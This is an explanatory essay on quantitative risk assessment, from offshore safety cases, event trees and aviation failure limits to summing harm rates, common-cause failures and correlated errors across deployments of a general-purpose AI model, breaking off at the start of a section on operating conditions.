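# Quantitative Risk Assessment for General-Purpose AI Models with Unbounded Uses

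## How does an industrial safety case put a number on one installation?

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) is a method for estimating how often an activity will harm people, and how badly, and adding up the estimates into figures that a regulator can compare with a limit. Engineers in the nuclear and space industries call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Operators of reactors, chemical works and oil platforms have used it for decades, usually for one installation at a time. A regulator can ask the operator of a platform how likely a worker is to die there in the coming year, and the operator can give a number and show the calculation. The same question has no obvious meaning for the developer of an AI model. One model may be used in millions of settings at once, many of which the developer never foresaw, and "the annual risk of death" could refer to one user, one product or everyone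 the model affects.

A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm, such as gas under pressure. A scenario is one sequence of events leading from a hazard to a harm. For example, the gas leaks, something ignites it, and the fire reaches people. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner, because the liner is a safeguard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

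A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and is built by companies into many products. A deployment, the counterpart of an industrial installation, is one setting in which people use such a model, with its own users, tools and permissions.

### What an offshore safety case must contain

Britain's offshore safety cases came out of the July 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Hydrocarbon leaked from a temporary flange and exploded. The fires then burst high-pressure gas pipelines, which fed the flames several hundred kilograms of gas a second. The accident killed 165 workers and two rescuers, most of whom suffocated in fumes in the accommodation block. This account comes from *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, a 1992 paper by Pape, an official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

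Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator make its own case for the safety of its platform instead of following a detailed rulebook. HSE would have to accept that case before the platform could run. Cullen also concluded that QRA suited platforms. Pape's list of reasons includes that many people live and work on each platform, that the risks are relatively high, and that platforms vary less than hazardous sites on land. This similarity lets an assessor apply failure data from one platform to another, but deployments of a general-purpose model have much less in common.

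*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, now in force, prohibit the operator of a production platform off Great Britain from starting it up until the authorities have accepted its safety case. The operator must normally submit the safety case six months before start-up, review it thoroughly at least every five years, and revise it after any material change. Moving the platform to a new location counts as a material change, even if the platform itself is unchanged. The operator must stop operating the platform if the authorities suspend the safety case.

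These rules concern major accidents, defined as fires, explosions, losses of well control, releases of dangerous substances and structural failures that kill or seriously injure people or have a significant potential to do so. The definition also covers failures of life support for divers, and any other work accident involving death or serious injury to five or more people.

All the arithmetic depends on one clause of the 2015 regulations, which requires the safety case to demonstrate that "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident have been identified". The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2020) from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, reproduces a nearly identical duty for Australian operators.

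The British rules soften the word "all" a little. A duty holder (the operator or owner responsible for the safety case) need only supply what it is reasonable to expect at the time of submission. In its general guidance for all workplaces, HSE likewise expects duty holders to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. The regulations are stricter in one respect for an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a mobile drilling rig. Its owner must identify the major hazards of every operation the installation can perform, whether or not the owner plans to perform it. A general-purpose model is more like such a rig than a fixed platform, but nobody can list everything the model can do.

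### From a gas leak to a number of deaths

Kaplan and Garrick reduce a risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers them in a table with one line for each scenario, and each line is a triplet:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, m

Here sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability, xᵢ measures the damage, and m is the number of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick define the risk, R, as the complete table. Each line stands for a category of events ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and the categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same accident twice.

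Rules in Britain and Norway created a demand for manuals on how to fill in such a table for a platform, and *A Guide To Quantitative Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations* (Spouge, 1999) supplied one. The assessor first sets a boundary by deciding which equipment, people and period the figure will cover. On a platform this boundary is mostly geographic, though some choices remain, such as whether to include the helicopter flights that bring the crew. A team then lists the hazards, typically by going through the design pipe by pipe and asking what would happen if the flow were too high, too low or reversed.

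For each hazard, the assessor then estimates how often an incident starts. Suppose a company records five serious gas leaks over fifty platform-years, for example on ten platforms over five years. The leak frequency is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 a year per platform. The platform-year is the exposure unit, the denominator of the rate; an airline might use the flight hour. If leaks occur independently and at a constant rate, five events give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true frequency of about 0.03 to 0.23 a year, so the first number in the calculation is already uncertain by a factor of two or three in either direction.

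More data would narrow the interval, but only if the data describe the same kind of event. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it reaches decisions, warns against both samples that are too small and samples so broad that they include accidents that developed differently. Choosing the wrong period can cause the same problem, because technology changes. Pape considered a company's own test and breakdown records the most relevant source, and industry averages a fallback where those records are sparse.

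The assessor works forwards from the leak with an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go one way or another. Suppose that 2 per cent of leaks ignite and that, once gas has ignited, closing the emergency valves fails to isolate the leak one time in ten. Each probability is conditional on the branches before it, so the assessor needs the chance that isolation fails when there is already a fire, which may have damaged the controls. Multiplying the leak frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path.

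| Path through the event tree | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, no ignition | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak, ignition, isolation works | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1 | 0.0018 |
| Leak, ignition, isolation fails | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 0.0040 |
| All paths | 0.1 | | 0.0058 |

The numbers of deaths come from models of fire and smoke and from assumptions about where people will be and how quickly they can escape. In this example, a fire kills one person if the crew isolates it and twenty if they cannot.

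When there is too little test data to measure directly how often isolation fails, the assessor can estimate it from the failure rates of components, using a fault tree. A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

Suppose isolation fails if the valve sticks (probability 0.06) or if both gas detectors miss the leak (probability 0.2 each). If the detectors fail independently, both miss with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Isolation then fails with probability 1 − (0.94 × 0.96) ≈ 0.098, close to the 0.1 in the table. If instead every miss is caused by dirt that blinds both detectors at once, the second detector adds nothing, and the probability of failed isolation rises to 1 − (0.94 × 0.8) ≈ 0.25. Engineers call a single fault that makes several components fail together a common-cause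 failure.

Accidents can result from human failures as well as equipment failures. Pape pointed out that hardware failure data already reflect average human performance at the sites that supplied them. Those averages may not capture rare, serious rule-breaking, in which case an assessor can only test how the result would change if somebody broke the rules.

### Ways of reporting the result

Adding up the last column of the table gives the potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths per year:

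PLL = Σ fᵢNᵢ

where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of scenario i and Nᵢ is the number of people it kills. For the gas leak, PLL = (2 × 10⁻⁴ × 20) + (1.8 × 10⁻³ × 1) = 0.0058 a year, or one death every 172 years on average. With the dirty detectors it would be about 0.0114, nearly twice as much.

A complete assessment repeats this calculation for every hazard on the list and sums the results. Suppose a helicopter crash that kills twelve people has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Including it adds 0.006 expected deaths a year, which more than doubles the earlier total of 0.0058. An assessor who forgot about helicopters would report 0.0058 and could not detect the omission from the arithmetic.

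A worker is likely to care more about personal risk than about the platform's total. Dividing PLL by the number of people who share the risk gives the average individual risk. For a workforce of 200, this is 0.0058 ÷ 200 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 34,500. This average depends on whom the assessor counts. If the company spread the same work over 400 people, each spending half as long aboard, the average would fall by half, but the expected number of deaths would stay the same.

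The average can also hide differences in risk between workers. Suppose the single victim of an isolated fire is always one of twenty process technicians, while a fire that escapes isolation kills people at random. Each technician then faces a risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, nearly four times the average, and everybody else faces 2 × 10⁻⁵. For a real worker, the assessor would add the risks of dying on the job in other ways. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a paper by a director of a British risk consultancy, mentions falls, drowning, road and air travel, and accidents with oil and gas.

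Neither PLL nor individual risk shows how many people might die together. For that, assessors draw an FN curve, which plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people, against N:

F(N) = Σ fᵢ, taken over all scenarios with Nᵢ ≥ N

In the example, F(1) = 2 × 10⁻³, because both kinds of fire kill at least one person. The curve is flat at 2 × 10⁻⁴ from N = 2 to N = 20 and drops to zero beyond 20. Summing F(N) over every whole number N gives 0.002 + (19 × 0.0002) = 0.0058, which equals the PLL. PLL is therefore the area under the curve, and an assessor who reports only PLL leaves out the curve's shape.

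Kaplan and Garrick think the shape of the curve matters a great deal. They call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". An installation with 5.8 × 10⁻³ accidents a year that each kill one person has the same PLL as one with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year that each kill a thousand, but few people would regard the two as equivalent. Kaplan and Garrick also think a full answer needs a family of curves, because the assessor is unsure of the frequencies. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst, similarly describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes.

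Practitioners have not settled whether PLL or FN curves are the better measure. Lewis finds PLL easy to explain and well suited to comparing designs for the same facility, but finds that it often favours the design that needs the fewest staff. Companies almost never set a limit on PLL. FN curves show large accidents clearly, but non-specialists struggle to read them, and regulators' limit lines on them differ by a factor of more than 100. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, steered inspectors of onshore chemical sites towards PLL, after research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight.

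### How low the figure has to be

Britain's numerical limits began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE set the maximum risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year (10⁻³) for workers and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) as broadly acceptable for either group. Lewis reports that hazardous industries around the world generally accept these values. HSE has a separate limit for single accidents that kill many people.

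The limit for workers is lenient. According to Lewis, HSE chose it because it was roughly the risk that miners, demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen already faced. Lewis estimates that a person would need to make 116 hang-glider flights or 200 scuba dives in a year to run the same risk. Actual death rates were far lower by the time HSE published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. In 1999/2000 they were about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. HSE conceded in that document that the limits "rarely bite". For new facilities, companies often set tighter targets, which Lewis puts at between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

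The example platform's risk from gas fires, 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, is about a thirty-fourth of the limit for workers. The operator must still reduce any risk between the maximum and the broadly acceptable level until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This test comes from a 1949 English judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which NOPSEMA quotes at length. In it, Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

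QRA can help weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. Suppose that better detectors and a second valve would cut the probability of failed isolation from 0.1 to 0.01. PLL would fall from 0.0058 to about 0.0024 a year, averting 0.0855 expected deaths over 25 years. If the work cost £500,000, that would be about £5.8 million per death averted. Lewis gives £6 million as the offshore industry's typical yardstick, so the operator should do the work. If the work cost £5 million, that would be £58 million per death averted, and the operator could probably decline.

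The test deliberately favours spending on safety. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under HSE guidance that has since been withdrawn, the permitted ratio of cost to benefit rises with the level of risk, from 1 to a suggested maximum of 10. According to the guidance, nobody had worked out how the ratio should rise between those two values.

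Some operators have tried to use QRA to justify removing a protection because the savings outweigh the added risk. NOPSEMA calls this argument "reverse ALARP" and will not accept it. HSE expects established good practice to be in place whatever the risk estimate, and inspectors do not start from the numbers. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines and preparing to republish the tolerability framework on its website, but did not intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025).

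### What quantification achieved, and where it went wrong

Quantification on a large scale began with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, which estimated the risk to the American public from nuclear power stations. The study used event trees and fault trees to trace how failures of pumps and valves could lead to deaths outside the site. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce one of its charts, which plots the frequency of air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters against the number of deaths. Such charts let people compare different kinds of rare catastrophe on one scale. Garrick later called the study a breakthrough, and named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others.

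In 1978 a review panel told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the study used sound event-tree and fault-tree methods but greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, but it did not reject the methods.

Two months later, an accident occurred at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. It began with minor faults and a valve that stuck open, and the operators made it worse. The study had ranked small coolant leaks and human error above the huge pipe breaks that reactor designers had concentrated on, and this ranking proved more reliable than its estimate of the total risk.

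In the 1990s, Britain's first offshore safety case regulations, which followed the Cullen inquiry, required operators to use QRA for certain measures to protect people on board. In particular, operators had to calculate how often the temporary refuge, where the crew musters in an emergency, would fail. Pape, describing the draft rules, wrote that the refuge had to last for a minimum time of at least an hour, and that the benchmark for failure within that time was less than once in a thousand years. Pape also insisted that QRA was not simply meant to satisfy a target imposed from outside.

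Operators nevertheless came to use QRA as almost a "go, no go" tool for deciding what was safe, according to Whewell, a former director of HSE's Offshore Division, in *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, a personal account written for the US Chemical Safety Board. Whewell writes that specialist consultants produced long numerical demonstrations with little connection to the daily running of the platform. Two experts could reach different conclusions from the same data, so a company could get the answer it wanted. Once an installation had an "acceptable" overall figure, its operator could use it to argue against any further improvement.

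The example platform shows how easily this can happen. Its estimated risk of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ depends on data from five leaks, a guess about ignition and the assumption that two detectors do not get dirty at the same time. Yet an operator who reports that figure against a limit of 10⁻³ appears to be about 34 times below the limit, which makes the £500,000 improvement look too expensive to justify.

Whewell's account is one insider's undated recollection, but others with different interests agree on the main point. HSE had warned in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that numerical estimates used on their own can mislead and result in inadequate safety. Lewis, whose firm does this work commercially, writes that results often vary widely, partly because of real uncertainty and partly because assessors omit hazards or miscalculate.

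In 2005 HSE removed the specific requirement for QRA from the offshore regulations. Whewell did not see this as a rejection of QRA and still considered it very useful for comparing options, because many of the doubtful assumptions apply to both options and partly cancel, but much weaker as an absolute measure of risk. The 2015 regulations still require duty holders to identify all the hazards and to assess the likelihood and consequences of major accidents, but the clause that requires this assessment does not mention QRA.

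## How can a per-installation figure be scaled to many deployments of one model?

A general-purpose model is more like a type of aircraft than an oil platform, because one design goes into service in thousands of places. Aviation regulators approve the design rather than each aircraft, so they have had to decide what a failure rate means for a whole fleet.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

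The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers to show that such a condition is not expected to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type. This means an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

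The number dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10 per cent of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system failures together therefore had a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking every hazard against a shared budget was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

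10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit thus came from an accident rate, and fleet size served as a check. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the check from a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye. They imagined 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year. At a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, any of the 100 catastrophic conditions would occur about once in thirty-odd years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never".

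Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, does the same calculation in reverse. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit would cause 0.01 expected accidents over those hours, and 100 such conditions would cause one. The chance of at least one accident would then be 63 per cent, so "virtually never" understates the risk.

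Fleets have also grown. Ladkin notes that Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 aircraft of the 737 family. If 5,000 aircraft of one type flew the same hours for 33 years, a limit of 10⁻⁷ accidents per flight hour would allow about 50 accidents. Such a limit protects a passenger on one flight equally well whatever the size of the fleet, but it does not cap the total number of accidents.

The FAA has kept the old values because safety in service has been acceptable. It does not treat them as targets for the accident rate, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Its approval assumes that airlines will operate and maintain the aircraft by approved procedures, so one figure can apply to every aircraft of the type. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model choose their own instructions, tools and users, so an assessor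 needs a separate rate for each kind of deployment.

### Adding up over classes of deployment

Let c label a class of deployments, such as health advice or software agents with access to a company's files. Let n_c be the number of exposure units in that class over some period, and r_c the rate of harmful events per unit. The expected number of events is

E = Σ n_c·r_c

If the events are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is

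P = 1 − exp(−Σ n_c·r_c)

Multiplying each term of the first sum by the average number of deaths per event would turn E into the potential loss of life (PLL) that offshore assessors calculate.

The values of n_c can be very large. In July 2026 OpenAI said that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A year earlier, people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, a figure that OpenAI confirmed, according to TechRound. A conversation can contain several prompts, so a billion conversations a day is a reasonable round number for a very popular model.

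Suppose one conversation in a hundred million leads to serious harm, so that r = 10⁻⁸. Someone who had ten conversations a day would wait about 27,000 years, on average, for a harmful one. A billion conversations a day would lead to ten harmful events a day, or 3,650 a year. To reduce the total to one a year, the developer would need a rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per conversation.

An average rate of 10⁻⁸ could come from the invented mix of uses in the table below. In the "after" columns, 50 million conversations a day have moved from general questions to health advice.

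| Class | Harm rate per conversation | Conversations a day, before | Events a day, before | Conversations a day, after | Events a day, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and general questions | 10⁻⁹ | 940 million | 0.94 | 890 million | 0.89 |
| Health advice | 10⁻⁷ | 50 million | 5.00 | 100 million | 10.00 |
| Agents with access to files and accounts | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 4.00 | 10 million | 4.00 |
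| All classes | | 1 billion | 9.94 | 1 billion | 14.89 |

Harmful events rise by half, although the model, the harm rate in each class and the total number of conversations are unchanged. A safety case that reported only the average of 10⁻⁸ would now be out of date.

Rushby's account of ordinary software explains why this happens. Software fails whenever circumstances activate a fault in it, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends on how often those circumstances arise. A language model adds some randomness, but its harm rate likewise depends on what people ask of it.

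People's requests change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50 per cent more messages a day and have tried twice as many distinct tasks. An operator who moves an offshore platform must revise its safety case, but users continually move a general-purpose model into new settings, and the developer may not notice.

The table also shows that an average can hide how dangerous one use is. Agents account for 1 per cent of the conversations but 40 per cent of the harmful events in the original mix. The FAA addresses a similar problem in aircraft. If a failure matters only during certain phases of flight, the manufacturer must show that it meets the limit in those phases, and may not spread the risk over a flight of average length. A developer could likewise report a separate figure of 10⁻⁷ for health advice instead of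 including it only in an overall figure of 10⁻⁸.

Aviation offers no precedent for applying this formula to software. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition that the current guide replaced, warned that its methods did not directly apply to software, because nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left after testing. Manufacturers instead had to follow a disciplined development process intended to make the software correct. An assessor who puts a harm rate for a general-purpose model into the formula is therefore quantifying the part of the system that aviation regulators chose not to quantify. It may also be difficult to get such rates from tests.

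### Choosing the exposure unit

For accidental harm, a suitable exposure unit is one that tracks how many opportunities the model has to cause it. Conversations are a suitable unit for bad advice. Agent-hours are better for unattended agents, because an agent that works for a day has more opportunities to cause harm than one that works for a minute. If an agent has a harm rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a one-hour job carries a risk of 10⁻⁶ and a 24-hour job about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who counted each job as one "task" would see the harm rate per task rise as customers assigned longer jobs.

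Whether harm is measured per user or per message can affect whether a product appears to be getting safer. If accidental harm grows in proportion to the number of messages, OpenAI's figures imply that the rate per user rises by 50 per cent in the first six months while the rate per message stays the same. Both rates would be accurate, but the public needs the total to know how much harm to expect.

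Converting between units also needs care. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, translate the aviation limit into one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years. That is correct only if the aircraft flies every hour of the year. At 3,000 flight hours a year, the same limit is one event in about 333,000 aircraft-years.

Deliberate misuse should be scaled by the number of malicious actors instead of installations, because it depends on how many people want to do harm. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of malicious actors by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. If 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year and succeed 1 per cent of the time, they carry out 200 × 5 × 0.01 = 10 successful attacks a year.

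Ten attacks in 365 billion conversations a year is a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per conversation. If the developer doubled the number of conversations by signing up schools and accountants, this rate would wrongly predict 20 attacks, because there would still be only 200 criminal groups. If a more capable model instead raised the groups' success rate from 1 to 3 per cent, they would carry out 30 attacks, but the rate would still predict about ten because the number of conversations would hardly change.

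Wider use may increase misuse by making a model available to people who had a motive but no means, and agents may let one group make many more attempts. An assessor can represent these effects directly, as more actors or more attempts per actor. For some events, such as theft of the model, the natural unit is one model for one year, however many customers it has.

Different classes in the sum can use different units, as long as each product n_c·r_c is a number of events over the same period. However, dividing the combined total by the number of conversations does not give a meaningful failure rate for the model.

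### When deployments fail together

The formula for the chance of at least one event assumes that the events are independent. That assumption failed on the platform in the earlier example, where dirt blinded both gas detectors and made the second one useless. Deployments of one model have far more in common than two detectors because they run on the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine the model's behaviour.

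Engineers often represent common causes with the beta-factor model. If each unit fails with probability p, a fraction β of that probability comes from causes that strike every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes particular to the unit:

p = (1 − β)p + βp

If 10,000 deployments each have a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in a year and β = 0.1, the assessor expects 10,000 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.9 separate failures a year. There is also a 10⁻⁵ chance that all 10,000 fail together, which adds 10⁻⁵ × 10,000 = 0.1 to the expected number.

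| β | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 10,000 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 63% | effectively zero |
| 0.1 | 1 | 59% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 (wholly common) | 1 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row. If failures are independent, ten or more should occur in the same year about once in nine million years. With β = 0.1, all 10,000 deployments should fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years. PLL would be the same in both cases, and only an FN curve would show the difference. Wrongly assuming independence also overstates the chance of at least one failure, so the error is not always optimistic.

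The model is crude because real common causes often reach only some deployments. A faulty update to a safety filter would affect only products that use the filter, and a newly published way of tricking the AI model might work only where users can type freely. The value of 0.1 is also just an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This rule concerns systems inside one aircraft, but it would apply naturally to a product in which one copy of a model checks the work of another. The maker could not multiply the copies' small probabilities of error together without evidence that the copies make different mistakes.

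A shared flaw can also cause harm one deployment at a time, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX. Every 737 MAX carried MCAS, software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that in December the FAA estimated that, if Boeing left the software unchanged, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800. If every aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for those 30 years, that would be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per flight hour, or 35 times the limit for one failure condition.

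The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The fleet then had at most 387 aircraft, so the estimate implied less than a 2 per cent chance of another crash in the next five months. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346, as FlightGlobal reports. The committee thought the FAA's estimate was too low, although the FAA may have been unlucky. The FAA had assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft.

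An error of this kind applies to every aircraft of the same type, and an error in a model's estimated harm rate likewise applies to every deployment of the model. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is 10⁻⁹ per conversation and a 10 per cent chance that it is 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. At a billion conversations a day, the expected number of harmful events is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 91) = 10 a day, but the true average is either 1 or 91 a day. The large number of conversations averages out chance variation but not the assessor's uncertainty about the rate.

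### Evidence that AI systems share errors

Using several different models may not solve the problem, because their failures can be correlated. Software engineers once proposed running independently written versions of a program side by side and letting them vote. If three versions each fail once in a thousand times and fail independently, all three fail together with probability (10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹. If a tenth of each version's failures were common to all three, that probability would be 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 times higher. Rushby reports that both experiments and theory showed that correlated failures "simply cannot be ignored", and that engineers have largely abandoned the simple form of the idea.

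Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared components. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed firms that choose among the same job applicants. They proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. This can happen without any breakdown or attack, and even when each firm gains by adopting the algorithm.

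Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing components causes the same people to receive bad outcomes from every system. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing an underlying general-purpose model gave mixed results that depended on how developers had adapted it. This is some evidence that β for deployments of one model is not simply 1 and depends on how each company customises the model.

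Different models also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A customer who buys a second model from another supplier to check the first may therefore get less protection than expected, and the problem may grow as models improve.

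None of these studies measured β. They counted wrong answers and rejected candidates, but to estimate β an assessor would need to know how often harmful failures occur in many deployments within the same period. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2024) listed "single points of failure" among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Yet Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events. For now, an assessor can calculate the total for several values of β and report how much the worst case changes.

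### Harms that no single deployment causes

Even with the right β, the sum covers only harms that an assessor can attribute to one deployment or to a cause that several deployments share. It misses harms that arise from interactions between deployments. For example, one company's agent might write an email that another company's agent mistakes for an instruction, even though each agent works properly when tested alone. The FAA requires manufacturers to assess an aircraft's systems both separately and in relation to one another, since several minor failures can combine into a dangerous one. The manufacturer can do this because it knows which systems are on board.

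With 10,000 deployments there are almost 50 million possible pairs. If each pair had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a harmful interaction, there would be about five such events a year, compared with one expected failure from deployments failing on their own. Doubling the number of deployments would double the expected individual failures but quadruple the number of pairs. Most deployments never exchange anything, so far fewer pairs actually interact, but the developer has no complete record of which deployments do. Touzet and colleagues add that laboratory observation of a model is unlikely to show how systems will interact with users or with each other.

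Other harms build up gradually across many uses. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. If a million companies each use a model to do slightly more work with slightly fewer new recruits, an assessor may find no harmful event in any conversation. Every r_c would then be zero, and so would the total, even if many people could not find work.

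## Which assumptions fail when the uses are not bounded?

To add up harm over classes of deployment, an assessor needs a complete set of classes and a harm rate for each one. Offshore assessors can supply the equivalent figures for a platform by relying on six assumptions, which are close enough to true for platforms that assessors rarely have to defend them. All six fail at least partly for a general-purpose model, and most of the failures tend to make the estimated risk too low.

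### The hazard list is complete

An offshore assessor treats the sum of the listed scenarios as the total risk. The true total also includes scenarios that nobody listed:

R = S + U

Here R is the true risk, S is the sum over the listed scenarios, and U is the risk from everything else. U cannot be negative, so S is a lower bound on R unless the assessor has overestimated the listed scenarios. The British offshore regulations require operators to identify all major-accident hazards, which in effect requires them to make U negligible.

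A regulator wants to know whether R is below some limit L. If S alone exceeds L, the regulator can refuse approval without knowing U. If S is below L, the regulator still needs an upper bound on U before approving. A list of scenarios can therefore show that a model is too dangerous to release, but cannot show on its own that it is safe enough.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) came to much the same view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They write that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. Lower bounds help an assessor find the most important routes to harm or compare safeguards, but setting thresholds and assuring safety require upper bounds or worst cases. This is a notable concession because Murray, a co-author, developed a method that estimates risk scenario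 by scenario.

If the listed scenarios account for a fraction k of the true risk R, then R = S/k, where S is the estimated risk from those scenarios. Suppose S is 10⁻⁴ a year and the limit L is 10⁻³. The true risk is within the limit only if the list covers at least a tenth of it, and nobody knows how to measure k. Jackson and colleagues note that the field has no objective criteria for a sufficient set of scenarios. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have established taxonomies of attacks. For loss of control over an AI system, analysts have no historical cases to start from.

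An offshore team can look for hazards by checking the design pipe by pipe, but no drawing shows every use of a general-purpose model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management standards start from a product's intended use. Assessors of advanced models must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other systems that people combine with it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

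A longer catalogue of risks would not solve the problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository already lists a large number, and many of them overlap. Adding them up would count some harms twice, which Kaplan and Garrick warned against, and would still omit any that nobody had thought of. The sum would therefore be neither a lower nor an upper bound on the total risk.

### The assessor knows the operating conditions

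The probabilities in an event tree hold only for one setting, so a safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting. The developer of a general-purpose model often has to assess the model before other companies have chosen a use or a setting.

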